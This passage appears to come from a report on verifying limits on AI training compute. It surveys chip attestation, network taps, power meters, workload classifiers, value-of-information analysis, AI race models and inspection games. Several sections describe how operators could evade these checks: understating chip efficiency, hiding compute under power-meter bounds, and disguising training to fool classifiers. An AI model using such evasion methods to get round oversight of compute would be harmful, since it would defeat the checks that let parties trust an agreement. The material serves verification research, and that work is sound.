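B can also hide spare capacity in entries that have records. The declared run needs 174,000 chips if B gets 40% of their nominal speed. If B claims that it got only 30%, the same run appears to need about 231,000 chips, which frees 58,000 for something else. A low figure is not evidence of cheating, because efficiency varies a lot even when developers are honest. In the conventional training that Donaghy and colleagues used for comparison, efficiency fell from 40.5% on eight chips to 26.6% on 48 because the network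 was slow. Predicting how efficiently a given cluster should run a given workload is an open research problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

### Signed reports, network traffic and power

Some of the missing evidence could come from the chips themselves, through a technique called attestation. When a chip starts, a protected part of it hashes the software it is about to run. It later signs that hash with a secret key, as in the location check, and includes a fresh number from the verifier so that the owner can't replay an old report. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an additional meter that would record clock cycles or another measure of activity. A signed total would give the verifier a figure for the accounts without revealing the computation.

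AI chips already have some of these security features, but their designers did not plan for a government that owns the chips and wants to falsify the reports. The parties would also have to trust the suppliers. If the existing chips prove insecure, their owners may have to replace them.

Network taps are devices on the cables between chips. They copy the data that the chips exchange so that a trusted computer can check whether it matches the declared work. Even the volume of traffic can be informative, because chips that train one model together usually exchange much more data than chips that serve separate customers. Some taps could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware next to them.

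Power meters are easier to install, and the operator cannot fake their readings if the verifier controls them. The difficulty is converting energy into computation:

energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The meter measures only total energy use. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 varied by a factor of 13.5 depending on the number format, and by a further factor of almost two depending on the values being multiplied. An operator could therefore do its declared work with less energy than the verifier expects and use the difference for hidden work.

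They call the largest hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out β, and express it as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. Suppose that the verifier knows the declared format and that the declared work fills a fraction h of the chip's capacity. Their measurements then give approximately

β(h) = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first expression is the energy limit, which rises because more declared work can mask more of the energy used by hidden work. The second is the time limit, which falls because more declared work leaves less time for hidden work. Its factor of 2 allows for hidden work in a format that runs twice as fast. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16, so in the worst case the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format.

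That figure is deliberately pessimistic because it gives the operator every advantage at once, but Kimpson and colleagues did construct a schedule that hid 0.41. When they gave the verifier the most access, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the observed conditions, the bound fell to 0.059. If that fraction also applied to B's 580,000 chips, it would come to about 1.1 × 10^27 operations in a year, slightly more than the cap. Extrapolating from one A100 to a company's whole stock is very rough, but power readings alone do not seem accurate enough to account for B's chip use.

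### Telling training from inference

A chip's power use can also help identify the kind of work it is doing. When a chip runs a model to answer a question, it passes data forward through the model. In training, it also works backward to calculate the corrections, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. These extra steps leave a pattern in the power use that a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) can learn to recognise.

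For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They tested nine types of chip, then spent five rounds disguising training in new ways and improving the classifier in response. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip, so that the operator's software could not alter the readings. Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, but he trained his detector only on permitted work, and it flagged anything that looked different.

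| Study | Results on ordinary work | Results on disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy across all workloads; 3.06% false positives | 95.2% detection on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% when the evader had studied the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen | At least 99% detection for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an additional test |
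| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | All 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so at the upper end an evader would need more than three times as many chips to finish on schedule. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide than training on one. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the multi-chip workloads, partly because of the traffic between the chips. This helps A, B and C, since a run near their cap needs tens of thousands of chips.

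But the tests were small. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, and his evader did not adapt to the detector. He also found that a faulty recording of the permitted work could make the detector miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the operator cannot tamper with the readings, which requires secure hardware that does not yet exist.

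False alarms become a problem at scale. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, B's 580,000 chips would produce about 1.6 million alarms a day, too many for any inspectorate to investigate individually. A verifier looking for a large run can ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands of chips that appear to be training at the same time. But a new product that the classifier mislabels as training could set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. In practice, a classifier may be most useful for deciding which records to re-run.

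### Six layers and a five-year estimate

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been formally peer reviewed, groups more than 20 verification methods into six layers. It addresses the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, even by states determined to hide violations. Each layer is meant to cover both declared and undeclared chips, so that one could still work if another failed. The table lists the layers with the main gaps the authors found in 2025.

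| Layer | Evidence it provides | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Carefully vetted designs, their adoption by chip makers, and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design |
| Network taps | Copies of the data passing between chips | Suitable taps, software to compare the traffic with the declared work, and trusted clusters for the analysis |
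| Analogue sensors | Power and other physical readings, combined with re-runs | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, better predictions of power use, and tests for data or code designed to fool a re-run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | How many people know about a violation, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | How well those involved can lie |
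| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | Whether other parties can confirm the findings |

The three personnel layers could begin with little preparation. The authors expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until their gaps are substantially narrowed. The 2026 experiments have since advanced methods for reproducing training and recognising workloads, but they did not produce the missing taps, enclosures or chip designs.

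Harack, Trager and colleagues at the University of Oxford reach a compatible conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that parties can already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common goal and, with some political limitations, agreements to share chips or knowledge about AI risks. They think rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their proposed system combines special verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, where computers would check confidential records. The records must stay confidential because parties may refuse inspections that expose their secrets.

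Their "yes" is more persuasive because they assume training can spread across many small sites and that algorithms may improve rapidly. But it is still a forecast, and five years is much longer than the one-year agreement between A, B and C. For now, these companies would have to combine sampling with inspections and staff reports, and accept that some of B's chip time will stay unverified.

### Reinforcement learning

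All the classifiers above depend on a difference between training and inference that reinforcement learning makes less clear. In this stage of training, the model writes many attempted answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the attempts is ordinary inference, even though its purpose is training.

Generating text can account for a large share of the computation in training. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of computation per token and a backward pass takes two. Generating a token then takes one unit, and training on it takes three. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the computation. If the model generates ten tokens for each one the developer trains on, generation accounts for 10 of every 13 units, or 77%.

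Different chips can write the training data and train on it, possibly in different buildings. A classifier would correctly label the chips writing the data as running inference, even though their work counts towards the cap. Serving customers creates a similar problem, since B might answer a customer today and train on the conversation next month. Whether the chips only served customers then depends on what B later does with the answers.

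The records can partly solve this. B has to commit to the data for every training segment, so the verifier can trace the model-written answers in a sample back to the inference logs and count the computation that produced them. This doesn't help if the training is undeclared, or if B generates far more answers than it keeps and omits the rejected ones from the log. Accounting for all chip time again guards against both.

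*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, partly because developers also improve results by letting finished models compute for longer. It found no comprehensive proposal for governing such computation. An agreement could limit total computation, whatever its purpose. That total would be easier to measure, but the limit would also restrict the customer services that A, B and C want to protect.

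### Limits on research

An agreement could also restrict research on better training methods, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* explains that this would be harder to check than a compute cap because such research can take little compute. It cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. That is a millionth of the cap, and eight H100s can do it in less than four days.

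A verifier would also have to judge the content of the work. Power readings may show that a chip is training a small model, but not whether the experiment tests a forbidden algorithm or a permitted medical application. To find out, someone has to examine the code, the data or the researchers' plans. *Verifying Restrictions* suggests that an AI system could review the code and report only possible violations. Inspectors would need to confirm that the system received all the code and that nobody had tricked it. The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms and describes whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the best for secret projects, and automated review as the best for declared organisations.

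The problem is less hopeless because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. The number of people who can advance frontier AI is also fairly small, probably in the tens of thousands. If research became illegal, many would stop, and the paper's informal guess is that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level. But AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves, and a verifier cannot interview them or count on one to come forward.

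Checks on large declared clusters would still limit what a secret laboratory could do with its discoveries. If inspectors reviewed every large training run for unfamiliar methods, the laboratory could not use a new algorithm there without revealing it. To use the algorithm secretly in a large run, it would need a large undeclared cluster, which is much easier to detect than eight chips.

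## What information about a rival is worth

All the checks described so far sometimes give wrong results. A classifier can mistake customer service for training, and a random sample can miss a false record. Company A still has to decide whether to stay in the agreement with B. How much the evidence helps A depends on how often it is wrong, what A believed beforehand, and how much harm each wrong decision would do.

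### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is breaking the cap. The verifier carries out a full round of checks and either raises an alarm or reports that it found nothing. It raises an alarm in 80% of violations (its detection probability, q) and in 5% of compliant cases (its false-alarm rate, f).

In 1,000 cases like this, B would be cheating in 100 and complying in 900. The checks would raise 80 alarms in the first group and 45 in the second. Since 80 of the 125 alarms are correct, an alarm raises A's belief that B is cheating to 64%. Of the 875 cases with no alarm, 20 are violations, so silence lowers the belief to 2.3%. This calculation is Bayes' rule:

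chance of cheating after an alarm = (prior × q) ÷ (prior × q + (1 − prior) × f)

The prior is what A believed before the checks. Although the false-alarm rate is only 5%, more than a third of the alarms are wrong because compliant cases are nine times as common as violations.

A's choice between staying and leaving also depends on how much it would lose from each mistake. Suppose A loses 10 if it stays while B cheats, 4 if it leaves while B complies, and nothing if it decides correctly.

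| What A learns | Chance that B is cheating | Expected loss if A stays | Expected loss if A leaves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no checks) | 10% | 1.0 | 3.6 | Stay |
| Alarm | 64% | 6.4 | 1.44 | Leave |
| No alarm | 2.3% | 0.23 | 3.91 | Stay |

Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe the value of information to a single decision-maker as the difference between the best results it can expect with more information and with less. In terms of losses:

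value of a signal = lowest expected loss without it − average of the lowest expected losses after each possible signal

A's expected loss with the checks is the average of its expected losses after each signal, weighted by the signal's probability. A gets an alarm 12.5% of the time, so the average is 0.125 × 1.44 + 0.875 × 0.23, or 0.38. Without the checks it was 1.0, so they are worth 0.62, while perfect checks would be worth 1.0.

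### When evidence stops mattering

A signal has value only if it can change a decision. A does better to leave once the chance of cheating passes 4 ÷ (4 + 10), or about 29%. As long as an alarm takes A past that point, the value of the checks in this example is

(0.1 × q × 10) − (0.9 × f × 4) = q − 3.6f

With q at 80%, this reaches zero when the false-alarm rate f is about 22%. Above that rate, A would stay no matter what the verifier reported, so the checks would be worth nothing.

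The period over which f is measured matters. If f were 5% a month, a compliant company would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. Leaving at the first alarm would then be a bad rule, because even if the checks caught every violation, f would have to stay below 28% over the year.

The prior matters just as much.

| A's prior that B is cheating | Value of the checks | What A does |
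|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | Stays even after an alarm |
| 10% | 0.62 | Leaves only after an alarm |
| 29% | 2.1 | Leaves only after an alarm, and could go either way without the checks |
| 50% | 0.9 | Stays only if the checks find nothing |
| 70% | 0 | Leaves even if the checks find nothing |

The checks are therefore worth most to a party that is unsure about its rival. The same alarm can also lead the parties to different decisions. If C started with a prior of 2%, the alarm would raise its belief only to about 25%, and C would stay while A left, though both had reasoned correctly. A verifier can at least publish its error rates, so that any argument is about the parties' priors, not about how to interpret the alarm.

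A can also ask for more evidence before it leaves. If a second, independent round of checks with the same error rates also produced an alarm, A's belief would rise to 97%. If it found nothing, the belief would fall to 27%, just low enough for A to stay. This second round reduces the expected loss only from 0.38 to 0.37, whereas a conclusive inspection after every alarm would reduce it to 0.20. The second round would help even less if both rounds could make the same mistake for the same reason.

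Which test is better can depend on the stakes. A more sensitive set of checks than the one above might catch 90% of violations but have a 20% false-alarm rate. With the original losses, this set is worth only 0.18. If a party loses 100 instead of 10 by staying in while B cheats, the sensitive set is worth 1.88 and the original set 1.42. A party that fears breakout should therefore accept more false alarms.

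These calculations treat A's prior as fixed, although B may be less willing to cheat if it expects the verifier to catch it.

### Why more information can hurt

A lone decision-maker can always ignore a signal, so having one cannot make it worse off on average, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes. In 1953, Blackwell proved the stronger result that adding noise to a signal, which he called garbling, never improves the best outcome a decision-maker can expect. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) explains that a decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule therefore does not prefer the garbled signal to the original in any decision problem.

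A finding that B complied contains no information beyond the evidence behind it. If B's behaviour did not depend on what others could see, A would always do at least as well with the full evidence as with the finding alone. In a game, however, B may act differently because it knows what A will learn.

Bertschinger and colleagues illustrate this with two manufacturers of the same product. Suppose, for example, that production is free and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. If each firm chooses its output without knowing the other's, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If the second firm instead sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first firm makes 6 units. The second firm's best reply is to make 3, so the price falls to 3, and the first firm earns 18 while the second earns 9.

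The second firm has more information but earns 7 less, because the first firm knows that its rival will see the 6 units and produce less in response. If the second firm had looked in secret, the first firm would still have made 4 units and nobody would have lost anything. The second firm would like to promise to ignore what it sees, but once the first firm has made 6 units, making 4 in reply would only reduce the second firm's own profit.

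In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it. In other games, it can hurt some or all of the players. An AI race is not zero-sum if a disaster would harm everyone.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find another way information can hurt. In their model, two companies would each rather stop developing a dangerous technology if the other also stopped, but each finds out only after a delay that the other has stopped. Each also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But a company also loses less by continuing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and if both companies do this, neither ever stops.

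In one numerical example, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. A plan to stop on the same date can work if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is shorter, the plan fails, and cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay drops below about 0.56. The thresholds depend on the chosen parameters, but the example shows that a partial improvement in monitoring can be worse than none.

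### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies whether competitors should know one another's capabilities. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

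A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − η, where η is its enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes skill more important relative to cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas at an enmity of 1.

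| Teams | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 11% | 32% |

When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weaker still, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind, which is much more common than a weak team winning. Lower enmity can make private information the riskier case. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information.

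### Adding luck to the race

The highest score always wins in that model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep the capabilities, safety levels and payoffs for two competing states but make the winner uncertain. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning follows a logistic curve:

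chance that state 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D × (performance of 1 − performance of 2)))

Here e is the constant 2.718, and D is the decisiveness of the race. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 88% at 20. As D grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. Each state chooses its safety to maximise

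(its own safety × its chance of winning) + (1 − η) × (rival's safety × rival's chance of winning)

A state that puts more effort into safety is less likely to win, but if it does win, the outcome is more likely to be good. How it balances these effects depends on what it knows.

In the unknown case, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same safety level, 1 ÷ (2 × η × the average rate at which better performance raises the chance of winning), capped at 1. They are cautious because they don't know whether reducing safety would change who wins.

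In the private case, each state knows its own capability and chooses more safety the stronger it is. In a very decisive race, a state with capability x chooses a safety level of x ÷ (1 + η), again up to 1. A weak state has little reason to be safe because its recklessness harms it only if it wins, which it is unlikely to do.

In the public case, both states know both capabilities, and their choices depend on the gap. Solving for the equilibrium numerically at a decisiveness of 6 and an enmity of 0.9 gives these results:

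| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 63% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 72% | 46% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 85% | 10% |

Disclosure therefore leads states to cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close, and to compete less if they discover they are far apart. In this example, only the leader competes less. The laggard is slightly less careful than in a tied race, but it rarely wins, so its carelessness does less damage. A distant laggard is more careful when enmity (η) is lower. In a very decisive race, its safety approaches 1 − η, which is 0.1 here but 0.5 at an enmity of 0.5.

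### When public information is riskier

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the average risk in the three cases with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. The unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one.

Decisiveness matters so much in the public case because the danger comes from close races. Two equally capable states choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (η × D), up to 1, so halving decisiveness doubles their safety until it reaches 1. In the private case, the danger comes from weak states that do not know whether their rival is close, and their choices change more slowly as decisiveness changes.

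The difference also depends on μ. At the values they use, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give almost the same risk, about 49%, for private and public information when the better performer always wins. Public information is riskier in that case only if μ is above about 1.44. The condition printed in the preprint by Emery-Xu and colleagues puts this threshold at about 2.8, but that condition doesn't match the earlier formulas, which their model should reproduce. The finding that disclosure is worse in decisive races seems more reliable than any particular threshold.

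Decisiveness can change during a race, as it did with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the US to forecast when a bomb would be ready. The US sharply increased its spending and ran the project with more secrecy and less caution.

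Emery-Xu and colleagues also match four historical cases to their predictions.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: low risk | US–Soviet missile race: high risk |
| Public information | Space Race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is the most useful case for verification. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. By 1961, when the US learned the truth, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of the build-up. But the US was reacting to a bluff as well as to missing information, and the model does not include bluffing. The four cases also cannot test the theory, because they were chosen to fill its four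 cells and nobody has measured the risk in any of them.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence against the idea that distance makes a race safer. In the experiment, players' positions in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development. Their measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict these choices once the analysis accounted for position and the history of play. The setting was highly simplified, but the result fits the reckless laggard in the numerical example better than a laggard that gives up.

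In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. A highly hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader uses it before catching up, so closing the gap lowers the shared risk. This is the opposite of what happens in the table of gaps above.

### The assumptions behind the result

In the race model, each state chooses once and cannot respond to the other's behaviour, and there is no agreement between them. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could play a different role where agreements are possible, because states could make their own restraint depend on what they see.

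The result also depends on how much the competitors already know. If capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to μ, the average gap between two states is a third of the range, so they could easily discover a reassuringly large gap. Companies that already compare released models know roughly where they stand. Results from unreleased models would surprise them less often, and if the companies are close, any surprise is less likely to be that one is far ahead.

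In the basic model, only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each state bears more of the consequences of the other's choices and invests less in its own safety. When both states' safety levels count equally, the safety level in the unknown case falls by 45% at an enmity of 0.9, unless it was already at the maximum. Including the risk from the loser makes the race more dangerous in all three cases.

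The model also assumes that safety reduces performance one for one, that each state's resources are fixed, and that everyone believes what is disclosed. The first assumption seems especially doubtful for AI, because some safety work also makes a product more useful. If cutting safety added little speed, learning that a rival was close would give a company less reason to do it.

### Publishing scores or only compliance

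Suppose the verifier in the example tests the unreleased models of A, B and C. It could publish the scores or report only whether each company has kept to the cap. The race model suggests that publishing scores is most dangerous when the companies are closely matched, hostile and convinced that a small lead would decide the race. That is also when they would most want to see each other's scores. Nobody has measured how decisive a lead in the AI race would be, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that this is difficult to quantify.

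*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a reason to reveal more. In the paper, two companies choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, below the maximum speed of 1. Disaster is possible whenever the leading model is more advanced than safety research can handle. The companies can agree to advance at rate g, each threatening to race if the other does.

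Hidden progress weakens the threat of a rival's reaction. If a company's internal models stay secret for a delay L, it can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts. When the danger is low, the companies race however short the delay is. When the danger is high enough, they can sustain restraint however long the delay is. In between, they can sustain restraint only if the delay is below a limit. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

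The two models reach different conclusions mainly because companies use information about a rival differently in each. In the race model, a company uses it to decide how much to risk in a single contest, while in the pacing model, a company can use it to punish a rival that speeds up. The second use is closer to what a training agreement needs. However, the strategy that sustains restraint in the pacing model depends only on whether the rival has kept to the agreed pace. A prompt and reliable finding of compliance could supply that fact without a published ranking.

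The verifier could therefore see the scores and publish only its finding and error rates. If rumours of a secret breakthrough were pushing the companies towards a race, it could add that no tested model had passed a stated level. This could correct a mistake like the one in the missile race without revealing which company was second or how far behind it was. The companies could also agree to disclose more information in stages. A minimum standard for safety tests would also limit how much close rivals could cut corners if the scores leaked.

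Withholding scores hurts whichever company is behind. Suppose B has the technique from the earlier example, which needs half as much compute as A's to reach the same result. A might learn this from the scores and leave an agreement that restricts it more than B. If A saw only a finding of compliance, it would stay. Once the tests are complete, A would be right to want the scores. Before the tests, when neither company knows which is ahead, both may prefer a rule that keeps the scores confidential.

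## How much detection deters cheating

The value of checks to A doesn't include their effect on B's behaviour. Game theorists study this effect with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who could gain by breaking a rule and would plan any violation around the checks. The field grew out of arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

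### The detection probability that makes compliance pay

Let B's payoff from keeping the cap be 0. If B breaks the cap, it gains g if nobody finds out in time and loses b if the verifier catches it. With a detection probability of q, B's expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − q) × g − q × b

Compliance pays at least as well as cheating when this is zero or less, which means

q ≥ g ÷ (g + b)

In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a racing company got 3 from joint restraint, 5 from breaking the cap alone and 1 in a race. If detection leads straight to a race, g and b are both 2, and the verifier needs a detection probability of 50%. A different penalty would change this threshold.

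| Gain from undetected cheating (g) | Penalty if caught (b) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 18 | 10% |

Weak checks can therefore deter cheating if the penalty is heavy enough. If B would lose only the benefit of the forbidden run when caught, detection would have to be certain to deter B.

When the verifier makes mistakes, heavy penalties also make compliance less attractive. If a compliant company faces the same penalty with probability f, it loses f × b on average, and deterring cheating requires q ≥ (g + f × b) ÷ (g + b). A false-alarm rate of 5% raises this threshold from 50% to 52.5% when the penalty is 2, but from 10% to 14.5% when the penalty is 18.

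### Why some cheating remains

The formula gives the detection probability that deters B, but a verifier that pays for its own inspections may not want to inspect often enough to reach it. Suppose the verifier decides each month whether to inspect B, and an inspection always catches a violation under way. The verifier loses 1 whenever it inspects, another 5 if it catches a violation, because the agreement has failed, and 20 if it misses one.

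If B were certain to comply, the verifier would save money by not inspecting. B would then cheat, the verifier would start inspecting, and B would go back to complying. In equilibrium, both therefore act at random. With g and b both at 2, the verifier inspects half the time, which makes B indifferent between cheating and complying. B cheats with a probability x that makes the verifier indifferent too:

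cost of inspecting = 1 + 5x, cost of not inspecting = 20x

These are equal when x is 1/15, so B cheats in about 7% of months.

In this game, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling B's penalty to 4 therefore leaves B's cheating rate at 7%, but it saves the verifier money by reducing its inspection rate from 50% to 33%. Halving the cost of an inspection cuts the cheating rate to about 3%.

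### Committing to a schedule

In 1966, Maschler showed that an inspector does better if it announces its inspection probability in advance and is bound by it. If the verifier commits to inspecting B slightly more than half the time, B's best reply is to comply every month. The verifier's average monthly loss falls from 1.33 to about 0.5, although it inspects no more often than before. The verifier announces only the probability, because B could cheat between inspections if it knew the dates.

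The commitment has to be binding because the verifier will be tempted to skip inspections once B is complying. One solution, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) takes from Maschler, is a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the inspected party can check. Another is to set the budget in advance. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) reports that, for nuclear safeguards, the international community agrees on how often to inspect and provides the money accordingly. This may partly explain why inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases, as *Inspector Leadership* observes.

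A fixed number of visits works less well. In Dresher's 1962 model, an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, while the inspected party counts the visits. Suppose the agreement lasts 12 months, B plans one month-long violation, and the penalty equals the gain g. Von Stengel's formula gives B an expected profit of 85% of g if the verifier has one visit, 55% with three and 18% with six. If the schedule is announced, B complies while visits remain and cheats once they run out.

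The verifier could instead flip a coin each month to decide whether to visit. This also averages six visits a year, but B never knows that a visit is the last, and its expected profit from cheating in any month is zero. The comparison applies best to violations that leave no trace. A large training run takes weeks or months and leaves records, so a later visit might still reveal it.

### Finding a violation early enough

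The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, aims to deter them through the risk of early detection. Avenhaus and Krieger model this by letting the violator's gain grow with time. If each undetected month is worth d and the penalty is b, a violation does not pay when

expected months until detection < b ÷ d

If each month of cheating were worth 1 to B and the penalty were 5, the verifier would have to find violations within five months on average to deter B.

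The verifier can make frequent brief visits or fewer thorough ones. Avenhaus and Krieger compare these options for a store with 100 sealed casks of spent nuclear fuel, where inspectors can visit every three months and make a complete check at the end of the year. To find a single broken seal within six months on average, inspectors can check 84 seals on one visit, 50 on each of two visits or 46 on each of three. One visit requires the fewest checks in total, but two visits may be cheaper if inspectors can't check 84 seals in a day.

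Deterrence also depends on payoffs, and Avenhaus and Krieger warn that inspectors can often estimate these only very roughly or not at all. Their model needs only the ratio of b to d, but that ratio differs between states. When IAEA administrators wanted to set one detection probability for all states, the statistician Carl Bennett objected that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". The same objection applies to setting one probability for all companies when their temptation to cheat is unknown.

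### A pause between two countries

In an agreement between rival powers, the penalty for cheating may simply be that the other side resumes the race. This penalty deters cheating only if the other side finds out in time to respond.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds this deadline into an inspection game. Gan presents the game as a test for proposals such as Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. As Gan summarises it, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, trains only in audited clusters, and opens its research to the other, while inspectors count chips.

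Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each chooses whether to pause or to advance secretly. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over the future is worth another 4, which they share equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. A country's payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by the value it would have if it survived, minus 0.8 if it advances or 0.2 if it pauses.

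| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| C: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: it advances secretly and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The order is that of a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0.

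Under an agreement, both countries pay for monitoring at a rate of m expected findings per month while a violation is under way. The other country has a response window of w months in which to act on a finding. The chance of a finding within that window is

q = 1 − e^(−m × w)

If the follower cheats and the leader finds out in time, the leader restarts and both get R. Otherwise, the follower gets T. In the terms of the inspection game, g is T − C, or 0.7, and b is C − R, or 1.5. The detection probability must therefore be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. Solving for the monitoring rate gives Gan's deterrence bound:

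m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] = 0.383

Over a 12-month window, this is 0.032 findings per month, so the leader would wait 31 months on average to discover a violation.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because a follower that cheats can then expect a payoff of 2.5, the same as if it had paused. But if it cheated anyway, it would still succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence offers little protection against a government that misjudges its interests or values control more than assumed in the model. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the required detection probability would rise to 50%.

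A leader that wanted to limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would need 0.19 findings per month, six times the rate that deters. Gan's countries would not pay for that. Cooperation gives each of them 1.5 more than racing, and each unit of m costs each country 27, so both will accept monitoring only if

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ 27 = 0.056

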